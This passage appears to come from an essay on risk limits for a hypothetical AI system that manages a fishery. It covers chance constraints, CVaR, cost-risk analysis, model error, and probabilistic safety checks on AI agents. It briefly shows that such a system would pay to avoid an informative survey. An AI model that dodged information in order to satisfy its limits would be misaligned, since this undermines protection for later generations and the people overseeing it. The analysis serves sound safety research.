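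In limited tests, a version that targeted only responses below a fixed score did worse than one that favoured responses more strongly the lower they scored. Zhao and colleagues suspect that, with a fixed score, the second model has nothing to learn from when no sampled response falls below it. For much the same reason, Canary, the training method based on Cantelli's inequality, does not count violations.

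The fishery's designers would face this problem when they estimate a CVaR from simulated histories. If they simulate 100 histories of policy Y, the catastrophe with 100,000 victims does not appear about 90 per cent of the time. When it does not appear, the estimated CVaR over the worst 1 per cent is at most 100, no higher than the true value for policy X. Even with 1,000 histories, the catastrophe is absent about 37 per cent of the time. The designers could train a second model to look for catastrophic histories, but they would have to correct the estimate because the search would find such histories far more often than they would occur.

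## What happens to a risk limit when the agent learns or replans?

An AI system that manages a fishery for two centuries will revise its plan after each new count of the fish. The limits described so far apply to the plan as assessed at the start. Each new count changes the probability of a violation and the outcomes that make up the worst 5 per cent, so a plan that satisfied the limit last year may break it this year without anyone having made a mistake.

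### When the agent would rather not look

Suppose the system can open a new fishing ground, which would bring a benefit of 10. There is a 5 per cent chance that a hidden disease has weakened the stock. If it has, opening the ground will push a later generation below the decent minimum; otherwise, opening it does no harm. Under a 5 per cent limit, the system may open the ground, and the expected benefit is 10.

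Now suppose that a free survey would reveal whether the stock is diseased, and that the system must meet the limit again after seeing the result. If the survey finds disease, opening the ground would certainly cause harm, so the system must leave it closed. Its expected benefit is therefore 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The survey reduces the probability of harm from 5 per cent to zero, but the objective counts only benefit, so this reduction adds nothing to the score. The survey therefore has a value of 9.5 − 10 = −0.5, and the system would cancel it if it could.

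Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, was the first to describe this problem. In his example, a sample of information has a negative value and perfect information has an even lower one. The fishery can show the same pattern if a cheaper survey misses half of all diseased stocks but never raises a false alarm:

| Survey | Expected benefit | Value of the survey | Probability of harm |
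|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 5% |
| Misses half of diseased stocks | 9.75 | −0.25 | 2.5% |
| Perfect | 9.5 | −0.5 | 0% |

The better the survey protects later generations, the less the system wants it.

The result also depends heavily on whether the initial risk exceeds the limit. If the probability of disease were 6 per cent, then without a survey the system could not open the ground and would get nothing. With a perfect survey it would expect 9.4, so it would be willing to give up almost all of that benefit for information that it would avoid at 5 per cent.

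Designers can make surveys compulsory, but this solves the problem only for the surveys they think of. A system that runs for decades also makes many smaller choices that affect what it learns, such as where to send boats and which records to keep, and designers cannot prescribe them all.

Charnes and Cooper were not convinced. In their 1975 reply, *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, they complained that Blau hinted at wider objections without developing them. Hogan, Morris and Thompson went further than Blau in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), calling the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Schmidt, Lorenz and colleagues review the dispute in *Climate Targets under Uncertainty* (2011) and report that a rigorous 1986 analysis by Irving LaValle confirmed the problem.

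Schmidt and colleagues trace the problem to the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that if an agent prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same third gamble into both should not reverse the preference. Suppose the limit is 2 per cent, plan A has a risk of 1.5 per cent and plan B has a risk of 0.5 per cent but brings less benefit. The agent chooses A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent carries out the plan it chose or a third plan with a risk of 3 per cent. The overall risk is 2.25 per cent with A and 1.75 per cent with B, so the agent has to choose B. Mixing the same third plan into both options has reversed its choice, which violates the axiom. Schmidt and colleagues cite a theorem by Peter Wakker that information can make an agent worse off if it violates this axiom, predicts its own later choices correctly and ignores what could have happened but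 didn't.

Their example is about climate policy. Climate sensitivity is 2, 3 or 4 °C with equal probability, and the planner may run a risk of up to 50 per cent of crossing a temperature threshold. A lenient policy avoids the threshold only if the sensitivity is 2 °C, a medium policy also works at 3 °C, and a strict policy works in all three cases. Without learning, the planner chooses the medium policy, which has a risk of one third. If the planner learns the true value first, it chooses each policy in a third of cases. If the policies cost 1, 2 and 6 (invented figures), learning raises the expected cost from 2 to 3 and reduces the risk to zero.

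Partial learning can have the same effect. A 50 per cent limit requires the planner to be safe for any climate sensitivity up to the median. In an illustration by Schmidt and colleagues, the median starts at about 3 °C, and new evidence can move it to about 2 or 4 °C without settling the true value.

### One limit for the whole plan or a new one after each observation

The dilemma arises because the system has to satisfy the limit again after each observation. Let m be the message that the agent receives, such as a survey result, and q_m its probability. Designers can write the limit in two ways:

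$$\sum_m q_m\,\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(V\mid m)\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{P}_{\pi}(V\mid m)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } m .$$

The formula on the left applies the limit once, to the average over all branches of the plan. The agent can always ignore the survey's result, so any plan that was permissible without the survey is still permissible with it, and information never has a negative value.

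But the system may now open the fishing ground even after the survey finds disease. The overall probability of a violation is still 5 per cent, because the stock would have been healthy in the other 95 per cent of cases. The limit therefore lets the system go ahead when a later generation is known to fall below the minimum, because the survey might have had a different result. In the climate example, the planner may make no emission cuts after learning that the sensitivity is 4 °C, as long as it would have stayed below the threshold in the other two cases. Schmidt and colleagues point out that this is the cheapest permissible plan, and call it a questionable recommendation.

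An agent could carry out such a plan consistently if it kept a record of its risk budget. At the start it would assign each message its own permitted probability, with an average of 5 per cent, and it could give "healthy" 0 per cent and "diseased" 100 per cent. The record would have to include branches that never happened, and it would be hard to explain to the people who go hungry why those branches matter. Capping the risk after any observation would protect them, but any cap below 100 per cent keeps the ground closed when the survey finds disease, so the survey's value is again −0.5.

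Applying the limit afresh can also make it too lax. Suppose the fishery's first planners set a joint limit of 2 per cent for eight generations. The first generation uses up the full 2 per cent and plans for the other seven to run no risk. If all goes well, the second generation starts a new count, allows itself 2 per cent and plans for no risk after that. If every generation does the same, the total risk is about 15 per cent. Each plan meets the limit when it is made, but later generations don't carry out the plans they inherit. If the first generation foresees this, it cannot meet its own limit even by taking no risk itself, because the other seven will add about 13 per cent.

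This is a failure of time consistency, the property that a plan judged best today is still judged best when its later steps arrive. Climate planners face a similar problem even without a formal risk limit. *Moving targets* (2015) uses a model in which nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies, and finds that later regulators tend to relax earlier plans even if they have learned nothing new. Under the preferences assumed in the model, the best target in 2000 is a greenhouse gas concentration of 450 parts per million, but the concentration peaks at 570 if each regulator wrongly trusts its successors to carry out the plan.

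### Bad news that leaves no permissible action

So far the system could always meet the limit by leaving the ground closed. But if a survey shows a stock so depleted that a later generation has a 30 per cent chance of falling below the minimum even with all fishing stopped, no policy can meet a 2 per cent limit.

A risk limit will often become impossible to meet if agents learn a lot. When an agent discovers the true state of the world, every risk becomes either 0 or 100 per cent. Any harm that it cannot rule out today will then be unavoidable on some branch, where no limit below 100 per cent can be met. Schmidt and colleagues consider perfect learning a reasonable approximation for the climate in the long run. A planner could replace the 2 °C threshold with 3 or 4 °C to make the limit achievable, but this would abandon the target, and information could still have a negative value.

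Under the repair described earlier, the agent minimises the excess over the permitted probability. This works when policies differ in risk, for example 30 per cent under one and 90 per cent under another, but it fails once a violation is certain whatever the agent does. Every policy then exceeds a 2 per cent limit by 98 percentage points, so they all tie, and the agent chooses the one that most benefits people alive now.

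Schmidt and colleagues accept chance constraints where planners can safely neglect learning, which may be true of a short aircraft flight but is not true of a fishery that lasts for centuries.

### Why a CVaR plan can reverse itself

Replacing the chance constraint with a CVaR limit does not solve the problem. If every violation counts as the same loss, the limit can be equivalent to the same 5 per cent chance constraint, and the survey is then unwelcome for the same reason.

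CVaR can also lead an agent to reverse its plans. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a very poor breeding decade, and no loss if the decade is normal. After a poor decade the system will have two options:

- **Rationing** leaves a later generation with a certain shortfall of 50 per cent of the minimum.
- **Gambling** leaves it with nothing with probability 20 per cent, and otherwise with enough.

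The designers want the lowest CVaR over the worst 10 per cent of cases. Today, the worst 10 per cent is exactly the cases with a poor decade. The average loss over those cases is 50 for rationing and 0.2 × 100 = 20 for gambling, so the best plan is to gamble. Once the poor decade has happened, the system recalculates. In the worst 10 per cent of the remaining cases, gambling always loses 100 and rationing loses 50, so the best plan is now to ration.

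The reversal occurs because CVaR takes an ordinary average of the outcomes in the tail. Today the whole poor decade lies in the tail, so the system gives no extra weight to the decade's worst outcomes. Later it draws a new tail inside that decade and counts only the worst outcomes there.

Sometimes the system is even certain to regret its plan. Suppose it uses CVaR over the worst half of outcomes, and an observation will show which of two equally likely situations it is in. Each situation has two equally likely losses.

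| Plan | Losses in situation 1 | Losses in situation 2 | CVaR today | CVaR after the observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 or 10 | 0 or 0 | 10 | 10 or 0 |
| B | 11 or 1 | 1 or 1 | 6 | 11 or 1 |

Plan B looks better today. Whichever situation the system then observes, plan A would have looked better.

### Nested risk measures and their price

A nested risk measure prevents such reversals. The agent starts with the last stage, calculates the CVaR for every situation it might be in by then, and treats the results as the losses of the stage before. With two stages, this gives

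$$\rho(L)=\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(L\mid m)\big) .$$

After a poor decade, the inner CVaR is 50 for rationing and 100 for gambling. The outer CVaR, taken over a 10 per cent chance of these values, is again 50 and 100. The system therefore plans from the start to ration, and still chooses rationing when the time comes. In 2010 Andrzej Ruszczyński showed how to plan with such measures over many stages. His method works backwards, like the recursion for the safest fishery policy, but replaces the average with a risk measure.

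Nesting makes the agent far more cautious than α suggests. Suppose that three generations each have a 10 per cent chance of a poor decade, and that the third is left with nothing only if all three decades are poor. The probability of this is 0.1 per cent. The ordinary CVaR over the worst 10 per cent is

$$\frac{0.001\times 100}{0.1}=1 .$$

The nested CVaR is 100, the same as for a certain loss of 100, because each stage averages over only the worst tenth of outcomes at the next stage. With three stages, the result can therefore depend on only the worst 0.1 per cent of outcomes, and with eight generations, on only the worst one in 100 million. If every generation restates the measure in this way, the agent comes close to planning for the worst case, and the problem with strict constraints returns.

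The effect is smaller when losses build up from many independent shocks. With eight equal, normally distributed shocks, the nested CVaR is about 2.8 times as far above the average loss as the ordinary CVaR. Designers can also choose a larger α for each stage. To reach no further than the worst 10 per cent overall, they would need an α of about 75 per cent with eight stages, or about 99 per cent if the agent replanned every year for two centuries. The right α thus depends on how often the agent replans, a frequency with no obvious moral significance.

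Another option is to fix the boundary of the tail at the start. In the Rockafellar and Uryasev formula, z marks that boundary. If the agent keeps its original z, it only has to minimise the expected loss above z, which is an ordinary expectation and so does not lead to reversals. In the fishery example, the original z is 0, and the system would gamble after a poor decade, as planned. This consistency does not show that the plan is a good one.

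### Putting a price on risk

Climate economists have developed a remedy that also charges for harm above a fixed threshold, which they call cost-risk analysis. Schmidt and colleagues proposed replacing the limit with a price. In the notation used here, the agent solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[B]-\lambda\,\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(V) ,$$

where λ is the benefit that the agent would give up to avoid a certain violation. The reduction in risk now counts in the objective. With λ at 100, opening the fishing ground without a survey scores 10 − 5 = 5. With a perfect survey the system scores 9.5, so the survey is worth 4.5. Since the whole expression is an expected value, free information can never make the agent worse off. There is also always a best available policy, because the agent no longer has a limit to break.

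This approach gives up the chance constraint instead of repairing it. Another researcher had used a utility function to make the value of information positive. LaValle (1987) objected in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* that the new problem was not equivalent to the old one and so did not refute Blau. Somebody also has to choose λ, and Schmidt and colleagues admit that decision makers find this hard.

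### When a target is already lost

Penalizing only the probability of a violation has a serious flaw, which Neubersch, Held and Otto (2014) found when they applied the method to a climate model in *Operationalizing climate targets under learning*. If staying below the temperature target turns out to cost more than the penalty for missing it, the best policy is to accept the penalty and stop cutting emissions altogether, because further warming doesn't increase the penalty.

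The same can happen in the fishery. Suppose a survey shows that a later generation will fall below the minimum whatever the system does, and only the size of the shortfall can still change. The table uses invented numbers to compare a fixed penalty of 100 for a violation with a penalty of 2 for each percentage point of shortfall.

| Policy | Benefit now | Shortfall | Score with fixed penalty | Score with growing penalty |
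|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict restraint | 10 | 5 | −90 | 0 |
| Moderate restraint | 40 | 30 | −60 | −20 |
| No restraint | 60 | 80 | −40 | −100 |

Once the system can't meet the minimum, a fixed penalty no longer restrains it at all. A penalty that grows with the shortfall still leads the system to keep the shortfall as small as it can.

Neubersch and colleagues turned this into a requirement, the axiom of sacrifice inhibition. If the best total for future carbon emissions is 1,000 billion tonnes, but delay has made 1,100 the lowest total still possible, the planner should aim for 1,100 and no higher. Held (2020), in *Cost Risk Analysis*, explains that the penalty must be convex if this is to hold for every plausible cost curve, meaning any curve on which each further cut costs more than the one before. With a convex penalty, each further unit of emissions adds at least as much to the penalty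 as the one before. The mildest such penalty is zero up to the target and rises in a straight line above it.

Neubersch and colleagues therefore charge for each degree above the target temperature T* in each year:

$$\max\ \sum_{t}\sum_{s}p_s\big\{U(t,s)-\beta\,\max\{T(t,s)-T^{*},\,0\}\big\}\,e^{-\delta t} .$$

Here s is a possible state of the world with probability p_s, U is the utility of consumption, T is the temperature and β is the weight on each degree of excess. The last factor discounts later years at a rate δ, which is 1 per cent a year in the main version, so a degree of excess a hundred years from now counts about 37 per cent as much as one today. Designers who reject such a discount could set δ to zero for the penalty.

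Held makes one exception to the axiom. If T* marked a real tipping point, there might be no reason to protect a system that had already been destroyed. He thinks the 2 °C target expresses precaution and does not mark a tipping point. A fish stock may well have a tipping point, but the people who depend on it still go hungrier the further they fall below the minimum.

### Setting the weight for the 2 °C target

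Neubersch and colleagues set β to the weight at which a planner who expects to learn nothing has a 66 per cent chance of staying below 2 °C, their reading of what governments meant by a "likely" chance. They then kept this weight when they let the planner learn.

Without learning, cost-risk analysis and a chance constraint with the same target lead to similar policies until 2050, after which the chance constraint allows more emissions. Cutting emissions costs the equivalent of 1.3 per cent of consumption under the chance constraint and 1.5 per cent under cost-risk analysis. Under the constraint, a planner who has a 66 per cent chance of staying below 2 °C gains nothing by bringing temperatures back down. Cost-risk analysis adds a charge for every year above the target, so it is worth paying something to shorten that period.

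Information now has a positive value. Learning the true climate sensitivity in 2015 instead of 2075 would have been worth between 0.15 and 0.66 per cent of consumption every year, depending on attitudes to risk and time, or up to a third of the cost of cutting emissions. Who benefits depends on the required probability of meeting the target. When it is low, nearly all the value comes from less warming. When it is high, much of the gain goes to people who emit, because most of the value comes from being allowed to emit more if the climate proves less sensitive than feared.

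Held later proved that the two methods give identical recommendations under simplified conditions in which nobody learns anything, people make all the important cuts before temperatures peak, and warming depends only on total emissions. More recently, Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz updated the same economic model with a newer climate component and also found nearly equal results for the two methods, according to FNK's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026), a news item from their research unit at the University of Hamburg.

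In their cost-benefit-risk analysis, Avakumović and Blanz also divided the penalty into an explicit estimate of climate damage to agriculture, labour productivity and health, and a separate penalty for everything not yet quantified. The explicit damages account for 58 per cent of the risk represented by a 2 °C target with a 65 per cent chance of success. The other 42 per cent presumably represents damage outside these three areas and precaution about the unknown. As estimates improve, more of the penalty could move into the explicit part.

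The calibration can go wrong if very high climate sensitivities are too probable. Held shows that for one widely used probability distribution, each extra tonne of emissions adds an infinite amount to the expected excess. Any positive β would then demand the greatest possible cuts, so a planner who insists on a 66 per cent chance has to push β towards zero. If scientists later ruled out the most extreme sensitivities, the expected excess would become finite, but β would still be near zero and the planner would stop cutting emissions.

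Held prefers to let the penalty stop rising at 5 °C. In his numerical test, ruling out the extremes then hardly changes the plan, which gives warming a two-thirds chance of staying below 1.95 °C instead of 2 °C. But the old flaw remains at a higher temperature, because a planner who learned that 5 °C was unavoidable would again have no reason for restraint.

### Is this just cost-benefit analysis?

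People who prefer targets usually distrust cost-benefit analysis, which requires a monetary value for every death, lost species and collapsing ice sheet. Cost-risk analysis also subtracts a penalty from a benefit, so they may suspect that it is the same method. Schmidt and colleagues partly agree, and call it a cost-benefit analysis "in a broader sense". But they argue that it openly weighs total cost against the risk of missing a publicly agreed target, rather than hiding hundreds of separate value judgements in a damage estimate.

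Held's stronger reply is that the penalty expresses how much a society wants to avoid conditions it knows little about, and does not measure damage. People choose a target and a probability of meeting it, and these determine the penalty's weight, so nobody needs to estimate what 3 °C of warming would cost. Held sees the method as a stopgap until researchers understand the damage well enough for an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

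This difference in where the numbers come from matters for harms that nobody can price, but it has less effect on what the agent may do. As with any fixed penalty, a large enough benefit to people alive now can outweigh the excess. Held reports a study by Roth and colleagues in which governments postpone climate policy but keep the original β. Under a fixed target, delay makes the remaining cuts more expensive. Under cost-risk analysis, the planner spends less on cuts after a delay and accepts a lower chance of meeting the target. Delays until 2050 could make the climate risk three to four times as large. Planners could recalibrate β after each delay to restore the 66 per cent chance, at a higher cost. If they don't, the people who delay pay less and later generations bear more of the risk.

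## What happens when the model behind the probabilities is wrong?

Because nobody can observe the probability that a later generation will fall below the decent minimum, the fishery's designers calculate it from a model fitted to fish counts, catches and weather. Every limit described so far applies to this calculated figure. If the model is wrong, the system can meet its limit every year and still expose later generations to a much larger risk than the limit allows.

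### Four kinds of error

The fishery model could fail in at least four ways.

- **Wrong parameters.** The designers may underestimate how much the stock varies.
- **Wrong tail shape.** They may assume a normal distribution although large crashes are more common than it implies.
- **Wrong assumptions about dependence.** They may treat two safeguards as independent although one hot decade would disable both.
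- **Omitted possibilities.** They may never have thought of a disease that reaches the coast in the ballast water of ships.

The table uses invented numbers to show how each error affects a calculated risk of 1 per cent and one of 1 in a million.

| Error | True risk if the calculated risk is 1% | True risk if the calculated risk is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| The standard deviation is 20% larger than assumed | 2.6% | 37 in a million |
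| The tail is heavier, with the same standard deviation | 1.4% | 1,900 in a million |
| Two safeguards always fail together | 10% | 1,000 in a million |
| The model omits a disease with a 0.1% chance | 1.1% | 1,000 in a million |

In the first two rows, the designers set their safety margin using a normal distribution. In the second row, the stock actually follows a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common choice for data with occasional extremes. In the third row, a violation happens only if both safeguards fail, and each has a 10 per cent (left column) or 0.1 per cent (right column) chance of failing.

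The heavier tail is especially easy to miss because it raises a 1 per cent risk only to 1.4 per cent. Designers who check their model against ordinary years, or even the worst year in a century, would find little wrong with it, even though the heavier tail makes a one-in-a-million risk 1,900 times as large.

More data correct some of these errors faster than others. A few decades of counts give a fair estimate of the standard deviation, but estimating the shape of the tail requires data on rare events, and estimating the dependence between safeguards requires cases in which at least one of them failed. Records from before the disease arrived cannot show its effects.

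### When the error is larger than the limit

Suppose the designers know that their model misstates no event's probability by more than η. All they can then guarantee is

$$\mathbb{P}(V)\le\hat{\mathbb{P}}(V)+\eta ,$$

where the hat marks the model's probability. If η is 0.001, a limit of one in a million guarantees only that the true risk is at most 0.001001. Tightening the limit to one in a billion would barely change that guarantee, although it might cost the towns a great deal of food.

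In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg make a related point about the reasoning behind very small probabilities. A calculation that yields one in a million may rest on a false theory, an unsuitable model or a plain arithmetical mistake. The overall probability is therefore

$$\mathbb{P}(V)=\mathbb{P}(V\mid\text{sound})\,\mathbb{P}(\text{sound})+\mathbb{P}(V\mid\text{flawed})\,\mathbb{P}(\text{flawed}) .$$

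Suppose an argument puts a risk at 1 in a million, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the risk would be 1 per cent when the argument is flawed, the possibility of a flaw adds 1 in 100,000 to the total risk, ten times the original estimate. The numbers used to calculate this added risk are usually guesses, but leaving it out assumes that it is zero.

### Choosing the plan that was lucky

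Errors in estimated risk do more damage when a system searches many plans for the best one. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans, each with a true risk of 2 per cent, and the limit is 1 per cent. It simulates each plan 500 times and accepts those with at most five violations. Each plan causes ten violations on average but has a 6.5 per cent chance of causing five or fewer, so about 65 plans pass by luck. The system then chooses one of these, which is certain to break the limit because every plan's true risk is 2 per cent.

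Adding safe plans doesn't necessarily help. Suppose there are another 100 plans with a true risk of 0.5 per cent, each slightly less beneficial. About 96 of them pass. Most of the plans that pass are now safe, but the system picks the most beneficial plan, which is one of the 65 unsafe ones.

The designers could test the chosen plan again with 500 new simulations, which would catch the mistake more than nine times out of ten. But this corrects only for luck in the simulations. If a plan passes because the model underestimates its danger, new simulations repeat the error. Wang and colleagues warn that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a learned model predicts too optimistically, and that small errors can accumulate over a long simulated history. They also point out that a model that predicts rewards can fail to distinguish two situations that differ in something that matters for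 safety. For example, a model trained to predict catches might treat a stock of old fish and a stock of young fish as equivalent because they weigh the same, even if one recovers from overfishing much more slowly.

Tests on the real system avoid the model's errors, but they can't establish very small risks. If n independent trials produce no failure, the largest failure probability p that is still compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

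$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n} .$$

Confirming a 1 per cent limit on the chance of failure takes about 300 trials without a failure, and confirming a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million. For the fishery, each trial lasts 200 years, so confirming even the 1 per cent limit would take 60,000 years without a failure.

### How much error can a CVaR limit absorb?

CVaR has some protection against a wrong model built in. Imagine an opponent who may change the model's probabilities but may not make any event more than 20 times as likely. To raise the expected loss as far as possible, the opponent multiplies the probability of each of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes by 20. This uses up all the probability there is, so the new expected loss is the old average over the worst 5 per cent. In general,

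$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(L)=\max_{Q}\big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L]:\ Q(A)\le\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{P}(A)\ \text{for every event } A\big\} ,$$

where Q stands for a possible true model. "Rare collapse", the policy with a 1 per cent chance of a loss of 80, has a CVaR of 16 over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. This is the policy's expected loss if a collapse is really 20 times as likely as the designers believe.

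A limit on CVaR therefore keeps the expected loss below c under every model that makes no event more than 1/α times as likely as calculated. A chance constraint doesn't provide this protection. If an event can be 20 times as likely as calculated, a 2 per cent limit permits a true risk of 40 per cent. The designers can get similar protection by dividing the limit by 20, to 0.1 per cent, but then even "minimal catch" would fail, because its risk is 0.2 per cent.

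The protection covers only errors in which the true probability is at most 1/α times the model's. Several errors in the right-hand column of the first table were a thousandfold or more, so covering them would require an α of 0.1 per cent or less. A disease omitted from the model has a modelled probability of zero, and any multiple of zero is zero, so no choice of α protects against it.

### Heavy tails

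CVaR depends on the part of the distribution that people know least about. In a power-law tail, the probability that the loss exceeds x falls in proportion to x to the power −a. Many natural and economic losses roughly follow such a law, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. The VaR at level u is then proportional to u to the power −1/a, and averaging it over all levels from 0 to α gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(L)=\frac{a}{a-1}\,\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(L)\qquad\text{for } a>1 .$$

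When a is 2, the CVaR is twice the VaR, and when a is 1.1, it is 11 times the VaR. For a normal distribution with mean zero, the ratio at the 1 per cent level is only about 1.15.

Estimates of a are imprecise because few observations lie in the tail. With 25 such observations, a typical estimate of 1.5 has a standard error of about 0.3, so the CVaR could easily be anywhere from 2.25 times the VaR (if a is 1.8) to 6 times the VaR (if a is 1.2). A chance constraint on the same loss is less sensitive to such errors because it requires only the VaR, which is much easier to estimate, and ignores how large the loss beyond the VaR could be.

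If a is 1 or less, the CVaR is infinite at every α. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that climate economics may face a problem of this kind. In Held's account, a fat tail in the probabilities of climate sensitivity, together with certain assumptions about damage and welfare, can make the expected loss from emissions infinite. Cost-benefit analysis would then recommend the greatest possible emission cuts, whatever they cost. Other economists questioned how widely these assumptions apply, but Held thinks the argument exposes a real weakness of cost-benefit analysis while climate damage remains so uncertain.

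The fat tail can come from quite ordinary uncertainty. In a model by Roe and Baker, climate sensitivity is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-f} ,$$

where f is the combined strength of the feedbacks that amplify warming. If f follows a normal distribution, some values lie very close to 1 and produce enormous warming. The probability of exceeding a given sensitivity then falls only in inverse proportion to that sensitivity, so a is exactly 1. This is the distribution that caused the calibration problem in cost-risk analysis.

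Howarth (2011), in *The Oxford Handbook of Climate Change and Society*, connects Weitzman's argument with what Page in 1978 called a "zero-infinity dilemma", a nearly zero probability of a nearly infinite cost. Weitzman did not claim that a catastrophe was likely. Page thought such a risk gives rational people good reason to act, but this does not settle how much they should give up.

Most losses have a maximum, which keeps the CVaR finite. If no more than M people can fall below the minimum and a is 1, then

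$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\mathrm{VaR}\times\Big(1+\ln\frac{M}{\mathrm{VaR}}\Big) .$$

With a VaR of 100 people, the CVaR is about 790 in a region of 100,000 people and about 1,250 in a region of 10 million. The region's population sets the maximum loss, and an error in that maximum changes the CVaR less than an error in the tail exponent a.

### Limits that hold for a set of models

Designers who distrust a single model can require the limit to hold for every distribution in an ambiguity set, a collection of distributions any of which might be the true one:

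$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ P_{\pi}(V)\le\varepsilon .$$

For some sets, this amounts to applying a stricter limit within the original model. The table assumes that ε is 1 per cent.

| Ambiguity set | What the planner must do | What the set leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| No probability is off by more than 0.5 percentage points | Keep the calculated risk at or below 0.5% | Larger errors |
| No event is more than 20 times as likely | Keep the calculated risk at or below 0.05% | Anything the model considers impossible |
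| The mean and standard deviation are right, but the shape is unknown | Use the margin of 9.95 standard deviations from Cantelli's inequality | Errors in the mean or the standard deviation |

Only the first of the three sets is designed to cover omitted possibilities, because it allows events to which the model gives a probability of zero. But it also makes any limit below 0.5 per cent impossible to meet. The second set can work with tiny limits, but it assumes that the designers have considered every possibility.

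Using an ambiguity set means choosing the set's shape and size instead of a single distribution. The set may also fail to account for errors in much of the model. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) observe in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* that robot planners with ambiguity sets usually still rely on a known model of how the robot moves. Similarly, a fishery planner could allow for any pattern of weather and still be wrong about how weather affects the fish.

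### Safety margins from trial runs

Natraj and colleagues have only an approximate model of how their robot moves, and the robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They measure the model's error directly, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. The method has four steps.

1. Draw a number of planning problems at random from the kind that the robot will face.
2. Plan routes with the approximate model, drive them with the real robot, and record the greatest distance between the planned and actual positions for each problem.
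3. To keep the failure probability at ε, choose a margin large enough to cover roughly a share 1 − ε of these recorded errors.
4. Enlarge every obstacle and shrink the goal area by this margin, then plan with the approximate model as if it were exact.

A route that satisfies the tightened conditions then succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever causes the model's errors. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

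The simulated tests used 100 problems to set the margin and 100 new ones to evaluate it. In one test, a car moved 5 to 20 per cent more slowly than its model predicted. In another, a small drone met random disturbances while the planner used a neural network trained without them. When the required success probability was 90 per cent, every drone flight that the planner approved succeeded. Without a margin, planning on the same problems succeeded about 55 per cent of the time. With larger margins, the planner found a route for fewer problems.

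The guarantee is an average over problems, so a method could meet a 90 per cent requirement by succeeding on the easier nine-tenths of problems and failing on all the rest. The guarantee also needs many trials. With 100 recorded errors, the method can set a finite margin for a failure probability of 1 per cent, but a probability of 0.1 per cent would take 999 errors. In principle, the planner should record the worst error over all routes that are acceptable under the model. Natraj and colleagues approximate this with ten routes per problem.

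A system managing a fishery cannot draw new fisheries at random and run each for two centuries, but it could compare old ten-year forecasts with what happened afterwards and use the errors to set a safety margin. That would help if the coming decades resembled the past ones, but climate change and the system's own decisions are both reasons to expect that they won't.

### When failures happen together

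AI agents that use software tools face the dependence problem on a small scale. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that removes confidential data from one file, merges the result with a second file and sends the merged file to an outside company. The first file has a 90 per cent chance of being confidential, the second has a 20 per cent chance, and the removal tool has a 10 per cent chance of failing.

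If these events are independent, confidential data leak through the first file with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent, and through at least one file with probability 27.2 per cent. In the worst case, the tool fails only when the first file is confidential, so that file leaks with probability 10 per cent. If the two files also never leak together, the probability of at least one leak is 30 per cent. A security rule that blocks actions with a risk of 30 per cent or more would therefore stop the agent under the worst-case assumptions but not under independence.

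The gap between the calculated risk and the true risk can be much wider. Suppose the agent runs the removal tool twice on the same file, and each run has probability p of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both runs fail is p squared. But a tool that misses a name on the first run will probably miss it again on the second, in which case the true risk is still p.

To find the worst case, Solko-Breslin and colleagues maximise the probability of a leak over all joint distributions that match each event's known probability. The number of combinations doubles with every added event, so an exact calculation soon becomes too slow. They use a faster approximation that tracks only the probabilities of single events and pairs of events. It can overestimate the worst case but never underestimate it.

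Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the new method on recorded sequences of agent actions, to which they assigned random probabilities. They counted a sequence as dangerous if its exact worst-case risk exceeded a threshold. On one benchmark, with a threshold of 20 per cent, simulations that assumed independence caught 60 per cent of the dangerous sequences, while the new method caught all of them without a false alarm. This shows that the method approximates worst-case risk accurately, but it gives little evidence of how many real leaks the method would prevent.

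Assuming independence can also make an agent too cautious. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues told the system that the input files tended to be confidential together, about 39 per cent of the sequences blocked under the assumption of full independence were acceptable. With the new method, which used this correlation, only about 2 per cent of blocks were unnecessary.

The worst-case method still depends on correct probabilities for the separate events. The designers estimate a tool's failure rate from past trials, using an exact version of the 3/n rule that also works when some trials fail, and they assume that an attacker cannot change this rate. Over long sequences, the worst-case risk can reach 100 per cent, and the method then blocks everything. For a fishery with a 0.5 per cent risk each year, this happens after 200 years.

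### The most pessimistic plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a check for cases where several theories of the world fit the data. They compare these theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote could miss a danger that only this member foresees. Listening to the most pessimistic member avoids this mistake but gives members with absurd theories a veto. They therefore consider only members whose theories are plausible enough.

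Each theory starts with a prior weight, which is its probability before the agent sees any data. The agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule and sorts the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction κ of the combined weight of that theory and all more probable ones. For each proposed action, the agent calculates the probability of harm under every theory it kept (the set T_κ) and uses the highest.

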